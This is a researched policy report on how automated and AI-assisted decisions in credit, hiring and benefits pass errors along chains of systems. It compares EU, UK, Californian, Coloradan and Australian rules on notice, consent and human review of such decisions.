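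ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports three further pilots in Utah, including one in which AI issues first-time prescriptions for acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve each prescription. The company can apply for lighter review only after physicians and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and a severe adverse event automatically restores full review. Doctronic does not have to meet that threshold. Agreement on its renewals was 91% on the first physician's verdict, which would have failed, and 97% with the second physician's, which would have passed.

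## Decisions passed from one system to another

A lender can audit its own software and still refuse the wrong people, because the data it gets from another company may contain errors. Consumer credit depends on companies using each other's results in this way. The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), explains that credit agencies collect and link personal data to predict how reliably people will pay, and that other companies use these predictions to decide whom to accept and on what terms.

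### One refusal and four parties

Suppose a phone company reports an unpaid bill of €300 to a data broker, a business that collects and sells personal records. The debtor used to rent Anna's flat and has a similar name, and the broker mistakenly records the debt as Anna's. A credit agency buys the record, and its formula puts her chance of repaying a loan at 91% instead of 97%. When Anna applies for a loan, the lender's software rejects her within seconds because it refuses anyone below 95%.

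| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data broker | The record and its origin | Whether to check, correct or delete it | Who loses a loan because of it |
| Credit agency | The data it holds on Anna and its formula | Which data count and how much | Each lender's rule and final answer |
| Lender | The score, the application and its own rule | The threshold, and whether staff review refusals | The record that lowered the score |
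| Anna | Her own payment history and the refusal | Whether to complain, and to whom | Which of the others made the mistake |

The agency and the lender can both truthfully say that their software worked as intended. If Anna appeals to the lender, a clerk will find a score of 91% and a rule that applications with that score must be refused. The lender has never seen the underlying record, so even a conscientious reviewer can't correct it.

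A correction at the source may not reach the copies either. After six months, Germany's public insolvency register deletes the entry about a person's discharge from debts, but an industry code let credit agencies keep their copies for three years. According to *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release from the CJEU, the EU's highest court, keeping the data longer than the public register does is unlawful. The discharge is supposed to let people return to economic life, but agencies were still counting it against them.

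Mistaken records are fairly common. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. About a quarter found an error that might have affected their score, and corrections moved 5% of the participants into a better risk category.

### When the score is the decision

The EU rule against solely automated decisions applies to whoever makes the decision, so in Anna's case it matters a great deal which company made it. The CJEU answered that question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved.

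A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The German court hearing her case noted that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that calculating a score is an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. It found that three conditions were met. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly,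 because the German court had found that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid one.

This puts the duty to explain the score on the company that is able to do so. The weakness is that the agency's duties now depend on how the bank uses the score. A bank that weighs it against income and savings may still be the only decision-maker, and the applicant cannot see whether the bank that refused her did this. In *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), the OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, put the burden of proof on the applicant, reasoning that the agency has no more insight into its clients' decisions than she does.

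Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since made it easier to prove that a score decided the matter. It ruled on four cases about SCHUFA scores in October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that a refusal soon after SCHUFA sent the score can be enough evidence. One claimant had received a table of the scores sent to a single bank, in which his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA calculates different scores for different purposes, so the range need not be an error, but its letter did not explain it.

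SCHUFA won those appeals, and a court in Dresden must now examine each score again. But the judges rejected its general claim of trade secrecy (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the ratings against each other. The judges doubted that this duty covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. People may therefore have a right to an explanation of the scores that banks receive but not of the base score, which is the one consumers are most likely to look up.

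Companies other than banks also use outside credit scores. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *The European Court of Justice strengthens consumer rights in credit scoring*, describe an Austrian woman whose phone company would not extend her contract because an outside firm's score suggested that she couldn't afford €10 a month. Regulators have begun to act against the scoring agencies too. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the agency KSV1870 from scoring a complainant for automated decisions without that person's consent, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*.

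PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simpler score and a free account where consumers can see their data. Anna could find the stray bill there if she thought to look, but the account would not show her the lender's threshold.

### Who answers for a chain

*Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain. Companies partly choose where that horizon lies. A lender's contract with the agency that scores its applicants could require reasons for each score, but the lender has little incentive to pay for information that might oblige it to reconsider a decision.

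In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus report a similar attitude among people who build AI. Many of the 27 AI engineers they interviewed thought that responsibility for harm lay with whoever worked before or after them. Dividing software into modules makes it easier to build, but also makes this belief easier to hold.

In a chain of AI agents, it is also hard to tell which agent caused a failure. Wang and colleagues looked at failed runs in which a content filter had shut down the coordinating agent, and found that earlier human reviewers had blamed a different agent in most of them. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that follows a decision from its source data to its effects, with an entry for every handoff between agents. For Anna, such a record would link the refusal to the score and the score to the phone bill, but it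 would also create another store of sensitive data about her.

Min argues in *The ADM moment* that privacy law suits agents better than laws on AI products do, because it applies whenever someone processes personal data, not only when a product enters the market. That is an advantage when decisions pass from one system to another, since each system processes the data again, but a regulator would still have to work out which system failed.

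### Errors that accumulate

If each of *k* steps goes wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each step in a chain of 20 has a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 18%. To keep that overall chance at 1%, each step would have to go wrong in only about one in 2,000 cases.

This formula assumes that no later step corrects an earlier one and that an early error doesn't make later ones more likely. Either assumption may be false. An agent that misreads a claimant's date of birth may get an error message from the next database and try again, or it may find another person with that date of birth and carry on with the wrong file.

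Akshit Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested the second possibility in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models the plan and all the facts needed for a long series of simple steps, so the models only had to carry them out. When they inserted mistakes into the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, so a deployer should measure the effect on its own system before relying on the 18%.

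Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed agent runs, which show how hard an accumulated error is to remove. Typically, two-thirds of the run passed between the first error and the visible failure. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again. A reset also can't recall a sent email, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents could repeat a payment they had already made. Because all 95 runs failed, they can't show how often agents recover from their errors.

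*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising AI agents. Agents that worked separately, without checking each other, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. A coordinating agent reduced this to 4.4 times. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parallel parts, the coordinated team did about 81% better than one agent, but on tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than one agent. An office that wants agents to process a benefit claim in sequence should therefore not assume that adding agents will make the process safer.

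These agent experiments all used benchmarks, not real claims, and the models have improved since.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 100,000 qualified people apply to all five. The number rejected by all five depends on whether the employers' errors are independent or come from one shared model.

| | Five independent systems | One shared model |
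|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in total | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Applicants with no wrong rejection | 59,049 | 90,000 |
| Applicants rejected by all five | 1 | 10,000 |

An audit of any single employer would find the same 10% rate of wrong rejections in both columns. With the shared model, fewer people are wrongly rejected even once, but 1 in 10 are wrongly rejected for every job, compared with 1 in 100,000 if the errors are independent.

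Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many organisations algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting one crop everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) summarises their result as showing that companies sharing an algorithm may hire weaker applicants than companies that each use their own, less accurate method. As a simplified example, suppose the shared algorithm overlooks 20% of good candidates and each company's own recruiters overlook 25%. Each company does better with the algorithm. But if two companies both use it, they both miss the same 20% of good candidates, whereas two independent teams of recruiters would both miss only about 6%.

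Later theoretical work is less pessimistic. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* also describes a model in which monoculture leaves employers worse off but applicants better off on average. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) reports that the same line of research also found a wider spread of outcomes for high-risk applicants. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss of overall welfare in this kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk. A small total loss can still include a severe loss for a few people, because a job that one applicant wrongly loses usually goes to another.

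*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from a real deployment. It uses records of about 4.2 million job applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that has applicants play short online games and trains a model for each job on the results of at least 50 current employees. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers typically rejected those. Pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for other jobs, so one poor performance could affect later applications.

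Among people who applied for four jobs, the models rejected 10% for all four. If each job had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. Among those who applied for ten, 4% got ten rejections. When Bommasani and colleagues allowed for each job's own rejection rate, blanket rejections were still more common than chance would predict, however many jobs people applied for. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. There, the number of blanket rejections was close to what independent decisions would produce.

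Not all of the excess is error. The study didn't test whether the games predict good work, and some people may have been unsuited to every job they tried. The earlier experiment used invented applicants whose CVs were designed to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, so some of the contrast may come from the applicants rather than the software. But an applicant whom the models wrongly rejected had fewer independent chances than the number of employers they applied to.

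Bommasani and colleagues then ran a simulation to see whether applying elsewhere would have helped. In it, 495 models scored 939 applicants, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. When the simulated applicants kept to jobs related to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

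The same records show how an audit of a supplier can miss disparities at individual employers. American regulators look more closely when a group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics passed this test for every racial group when all jobs were pooled, but 10.6% of the jobs failed it for Black applicants when each job was tested separately. Those jobs received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. New York City's guidance on hiring audits allows a supplier to pool data from several employers, which could conceal such differences.

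Systems bought from different suppliers may not make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. The paper also simulated employers using these models to rank applicants, but it did not observe real hiring.

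In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture, five years after Raghavan helped start the debate. They doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that someone is excluded everywhere, and they don't find the other objections decisive in general. Their doubt is reasonable if the alternative is five recruiters who all distrust a gap in a CV, because those recruiters' errors are correlated too, but it is harder to reconcile with the pymetrics data.

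A shared model might also be more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 2% of the 100,000 applicants, wrong rejections would fall from 50,000 to 10,000, but the number of people wrongly rejected for all five jobs would rise from one to 2,000. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a fifth rejection is than a first, and it may be far worse for somebody who needs a job to pay the rent.

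### Systems that react to each other

Systems can also cause harm together even when each follows its own rules correctly. A well-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed in a joint report that September.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software holds investments very briefly, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. These trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

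The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points that day, or 9%, and regained most of the loss within minutes. Some shares traded for a cent. Prices began to recover after the futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. People could set the rules beforehand and cancel trades at absurd prices afterwards, but only another machine could intervene during those seconds. The causes are still disputed, and a British trader later admitted placing deceptive orders that day.

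The flash crash concerned prices, but a similar loop can affect a borrower. In an invented example, a customer owes €3,000 on two credit cards with limits of €5,000 each, which is 30% of the available credit. One bank's software cuts its limit to €1,000 as a precaution. The customer now uses 50%, which lowers the credit score, and the second bank's software responds by cutting its limit to €3,000. Usage rises to 75%, although the customer has borrowed nothing more. Banks usually report such changes over days or weeks, so people have time to step in, but each bank sees only that the score is falling, not its own part in the fall. Neither this example nor the flash crash shows how often such loops occur in lending.

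### How a chain can be safer than one decision-maker

Chains can also contain checks that a single decision-maker lacks. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant only if two models both recommend it, and each model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the pair wrongly rejects 1%. If the second model repeats half of the first one's errors, the pair wrongly rejects 5%, and if the two models are copies, 10%. This protection also increases wrongful acceptances. If each model alone wrongly accepts 5% of unqualified people, the pair may accept almost 10%.

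Independence need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. A supplier could therefore give different employers different models. An employer can also choose a second check that uses other evidence, such as a work sample in addition to the games. Such a check is more likely to catch a different kind of mistake.

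Similarly, in the chain of 20 steps, a check after each step that catches 80% of errors would reduce the chance of an uncorrected error from 18% to about 4%. But if each check also wrongly stops 1% of sound cases, the 20 checks together will stop 18% of the people whose cases contain no error. After studying past failures, Wang and colleagues judged that the most useful controls for agents would be having independent reviewers read the evidence the agents had ignored, and rechecking agents' beliefs against the outside world. They did not test these controls in new runs.

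Limits on transactions reduce harm even if nobody notices an error. An agent that can change only 20 accounts an hour cannot harm 10,000 people overnight. A circuit breaker stops the system when its behaviour changes sharply. Suppose a benefits office normally refuses 5% of claims and decides 1,000 a day. It could hold all further refusals whenever it refuses 12 or more claims in a batch of 100. At the normal rate, this would happen by chance about once a month. If a faulty data feed tripled the refusal rate, the breaker would have an 84% chance of stopping the system after the first 100 claims, when about ten people would have lost a benefit because of the fault. Without the breaker, about 100 people would have lost one by the end of the day.

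Financial markets have used such devices, with mixed results. After the flash crash, regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, these pauses halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, which made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. A benefits office would face a comparable problem if it held every payment as well as refusals, because claimants would go without money while staff looked for the fault.

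A breaker also protects only the part of the chain that its owner controls. Anna's lender can suspend its refusals, but the broker will go on selling the record of the unpaid bill to other companies. To protect her from those companies, the broker would have to keep a list of everyone who bought the record and send each buyer the correction.

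## What laws require: notice, consent and human review

Anna was refused a loan because of a bill that was never hers. She needs the law to make somebody tell her about the record and look at it again. The EU restricts automated decisions, Britain and some American states allow them on conditions, and Australia only requires organisations to disclose them. The table compares six laws as of early December 2026. Only the GDPR (the EU's general data protection law) and the British Act already apply to the decisions described here.

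| Law and starting date | What triggers it | When people are told | Whether they can refuse | Who reviews | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 (since 2018) | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | When the organisation collects their data, and on request | The decision is unlawful without an exception, one of which is explicit consent | A person at the organisation, on request | Data protection authorities, and courts if people sue |
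| EU: AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 (from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Use of a high-risk AI system to make a decision or assist with it | When the system is used on them, with an explanation on request | No | Trained overseers, but nobody has a right to individual review | National authorities |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (since February 2026) | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | In a privacy notice, and about decisions taken | Not usually | A person at the organisation, on request | The ICO, and courts if people sue |
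| California: privacy regulations (from 1 January 2027) | Software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making | Before use, with more on request | Yes, with exceptions that cover many hiring tools | A human, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Software output that materially influences a consequential decision | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse outcome | No | A trained person with authority, where commercially reasonable | The attorney general alone |
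| Australia: Privacy Act amendments (from 10 December 2026) | A program that makes a significant decision or does something substantially and directly related to it | In the privacy policy | No | Nobody | The privacy regulator |

### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. The rule covers every kind of software, from a crude formula to a language model.

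Three exceptions allow an organisation to let software decide: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records.

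Consent is of limited use in justifying automated decisions. The GDPR requires people to give it freely, which a job applicant can hardly do if they expect refusing to end their application. An employer could solve this by offering a human assessment that is as quick and gives applicants the same chance of success, but it would then have to run two selection processes.

The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about such automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. They must do this when they collect the data, before any decision exists, so the information can only be general. Afterwards the person can ask for more. In the case of the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the organisation must then explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data,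 in a form she can understand, and that giving her only the formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, an authority or a court has to weigh that claim against her right to know.

A weakness of the GDPR is that a person has to ask for an explanation. An American lender must send its reasons with a refusal, but the GDPR doesn't generally require organizations to tell people that software made a particular decision.

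### How the word "solely" rewards a nominal reviewer

Suppose an employer's software rejects 10,000 applicants a year. If the employer admits that software alone decides, it needs an exception and has to offer human review. If 3% of the rejected applicants ask for a review and each takes 30 minutes, the total is 150 hours. The employer could instead pay a clerk to spend five seconds confirming each rejection, which would take about 14 hours and let the employer claim that Article 22 doesn't apply.

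A clerk's five-second review protects nobody, and it deprives applicants of their right to a proper review. As a result, an employer that is open about its use of software has heavier legal obligations than one that disguises it.

A token review, in which a person signs off on an automated decision without really considering it, is not lawful. EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. But a token review is hard to prove. A rejection email signed by a recruiter looks the same whether the recruiter spent five seconds or 20 minutes on the file, and few applicants will go to court to find out. The SCHUFA ruling leaves a similar problem of proof, because it depends on how heavily a client relied on a score.

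Legislators have two ways to close the loophole. They can define what a human must do for a decision to count as human, as Britain and California have done. Or they can drop the word "solely" and regulate any software that has a real influence on the outcome, as Colorado has. The second approach removes the incentive to hire a nominal reviewer, because doing so no longer changes the deployer's duties. But it also requires employers to give notices and keep records when their staff make their own careful decisions with some help from a score.

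The definitions also set no standard for the reviewer's performance, only conditions such as training and authority. A recruiter could be qualified and free to disagree with the software and still miss many of its mistakes, as the experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. The applicant would then lose the protections for automated decisions.

### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

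The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products. It lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness and assessing eligibility for public benefits, and applies whether or not a human makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, though experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to prevent it.

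Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them, keep their logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using one at work. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, so an overseer on the loop can be enough.

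Article 86 gives a person who receives an adverse decision the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. Someone who learns that the software misread their diploma has to use the GDPR or employment law to get the mistake corrected.

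The Act also does not cover some of the worst failures in this field, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. It would probably not have covered Robodebt's income averaging.

None of these duties helps applicants yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, announced in *Artificial Intelligence* the final adoption of a law that postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, so an applicant can hardly use it sooner.

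### The dispute over reforming Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a complete list of the cases where they are allowed. It would also establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

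In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities objected in part to both changes. The opinion comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions. They point out that the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody complains. This matters because people can't invoke a right if they don't know that software made a decision about them. The authorities want the article to state that significant decisions "shall not be based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies, and want a clarification that people can still invoke it as a right.

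A list of permitted cases and a prohibition with the same exceptions permit the same things on paper, but the wording could still affect doubtful cases. A judge will tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly but may read a list of permissions generously. The authorities fear the generous reading, but nobody can yet show how courts would treat the new text.

The Commission and the EDPB and EDPS also disagree about when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Suppose a bank's software can decide on a loan in ten seconds and a clerk can do it in two days. The EDPB and EDPS accept that the clerk's existence does not by itself make the software unnecessary. Under the Commission's explanatory text, the bank would have to choose the less intrusive option only among equally effective automated ones. The EDPB and EDPS would have it consider human decisions too, so an automated decision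 would be necessary only if there were no equally effective and less intrusive means, "automated or not".

The effect of the authorities' version depends largely on whether speed counts as part of effectiveness. If it does, a clerk who takes two days to answer will almost never be as effective as a system that takes ten seconds, and their version would change little for banks. If being effective only means reaching a sound decision, their version could rule out many automated refusals.

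Member states first moved towards the critics. In its *Assessment of the first draft*, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, welcomes an early Council compromise that dropped the Commission's rewrite and left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi had worried that the rewrite would make it easier to justify automated decisions on the basis of a contract. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), brought back a recital on the subject. Recitals explain a law's articles but are not binding by themselves. This one appears to describe Article 22 as a right again, while accepting the Commission's point that a decision can be automated even if a human could make it.

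Some supporters of reform dislike this technique. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects that the Council was cutting the binding text and expanding the recitals, which leaves regulators more room to interpret the law. The criticism is aimed at the whole package, but it fits the May recital well. A regulator can read the recital's wording in two ways, so it gives a bank little certainty about whether it may automate its refusals.

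EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards on using sensitive data in biometric checks and AI training. White does not mention Article 22, so the May draft remains the better guide to the governments' thinking on that article.

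The European Parliament has not adopted a position. A joint draft report by two of its committees largely keeps the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). More than 1,000 amendments have been proposed, and talks with the Council can begin only after Parliament settles its own text (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Until both institutions agree on a final law, the original Article 22 applies.

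### Britain's permission with safeguards

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened it. An organisation may now let software make most kinds of significant decision without a contract, a special law or consent, though it still needs a lawful basis for using the data, as it does for any other processing. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

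In return, the organisation must provide safeguards by informing people about the decisions it has taken, letting them make representations, and letting them obtain human intervention and contest the result. These duties apply when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". This test replaces one based on the mere absence of a human, so the Act still applies if a clerk spends five seconds confirming each result.

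The case for this approach is that the exceptions to Article 22 made employers and lenders argue about whether automated decisions were necessary, when applicants mostly wanted mistakes fixed. An employer can now be open about its software without admitting to a breach. Whether employers become more open depends on enforcement, because an employer that expects nobody to check will still find a nominal reviewer cheaper than the safeguards.

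The protection also comes later than before. A prohibition requires the organisation to justify automation before starting, whereas the British Act usually lets it start and leaves the person wrongly refused to object, so most of the errors remain if few people do.

The Act also lets ministers make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. These could settle hard cases, but a broad definition would reopen the loophole that the requirement for meaningful involvement was meant to close.

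### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy agency issued its rules under the state's consumer privacy law. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. They apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size or with large amounts of personal data, so they don't cover a county benefits office.

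The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them only if a human is involved in a way that passes all three parts of a test:

1. the person knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
2. the person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
3. the person has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

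This is close to the definition of meaningful human review used earlier. A clerk who sees only a score does not meet the second part, and one who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score may not meet the third.

When the rules apply, the business must give notice before it uses the technology. The notice must explain why the business is using the technology, how it works, and how people can opt out or ask for more information. People who ask later can learn about the logic and the outcome in their own case.

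The right to opt out has large exceptions. A business doesn't have to offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer doesn't have to offer it for a hiring tool used only to assess whether applicants can do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Employers have a practical reason to want this exception, since they would struggle to compare applicants scored by software with those who had opted out. But it means that applicants may be unable to refuse the software and, if rejected, may have no right to appeal to a human.

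California legislators have tried to go further for people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025, objecting in part that its notice requirements would cover even harmless tools. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 in 2026. As introduced, it focuses on discipline and dismissal and would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system for either. The narrower scope answers part of Newsom's objection. But banning only sole reliance again gives employers an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, unless the bill also requires the reviewer to look for independent evidence.

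### Colorado's duty of review where it is commercially reasonable

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI decisions in 2024, but legislators postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. It would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, with risk-management programmes and regular impact assessments. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May 2026, both chambers passed it with few votes against, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

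The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. Its duties apply when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The duties can therefore apply even when a person makes the decision.

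Before the decision, the deployer only has to post a prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form. After an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or a much worse price or wage, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. If the deployer withholds something as a trade secret, it must tell the person.

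People can correct factual errors in their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the software wrongly recorded someone's licence as expired, they can correct the date. The Act then gives them an opportunity for meaningful human review and reconsideration. It describes a good reviewer better than most laws do. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output".

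The deployer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act does not define. The 2024 law had required human review on appeal if it was technically feasible, but the test is now what a company can reasonably afford. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing everyone would take almost 1,700 hours, which the employer might call unreasonable, but if 3% ask for a review, the work would take 50 hours. Whether the employer owes reviews could depend on which figure a regulator accepts.

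Unlike the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Colorado's wording mentions only the cost of the safeguard. The attorney general must write rules to implement this section by January 2027, and could also consider the applicant's loss in them.

Exclusions narrow the Act further. It does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for human review without producing a score, a recommendation or another influential inference, so a supplier might escape the law by replacing a score with a persuasive summary. The Act also excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology, which, read broadly, would include a system like Michigan's MiDAS. Most of the Act does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they make employment decisions, so it would do little for patients in disputes like those with Cigna and UnitedHealth.

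The Act does address chains in which one company develops a system and another deploys it. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and important updates. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court divides the fault between developer and deployer according to what each did, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Lenders and employers therefore have a reason to ask questions about the software they buy.

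Enforcement looks thin. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so people cannot sue under the Act, though they keep their rights under other laws. Until 2030, if the attorney general considers a violation correctable, the company gets 60 days to correct it unless it broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming that covering every employer, lender and landlord in the state needs 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. The attorney general can add staff from elsewhere.

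### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government may try to block such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states that keep AI laws the administration considers burdensome could also lose some broadband funding.

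The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law by name, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. Colorado has since dropped the duty the order objected to. The new law is still vulnerable because it mostly requires disclosure, and the order also targets disclosure rules that might violate companies' right to free speech.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so employers in Colorado and California still have to prepare for 1 January.

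### Australia's disclosure in a privacy policy

Australia's new rule is the weakest of the six. From 10 December 2026, an organisation covered by the Privacy Act must state in its privacy policy the kinds of significant decisions its computer programs make and the kinds of personal information they use. The duty also covers decisions to which a program contributes substantially and directly, so having a person sign off on the decision does not remove it. Most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt from the Act.

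The rule does not require anyone to notify the person concerned or explain an individual decision, and it gives nobody a right to refuse or to obtain human review. It therefore falls well short of what the Robodebt royal commission recommended. Privacy policies can still help journalists, unions and regulators, who may notice from several of them that organisations are using the same kind of software to make decisions about many people.

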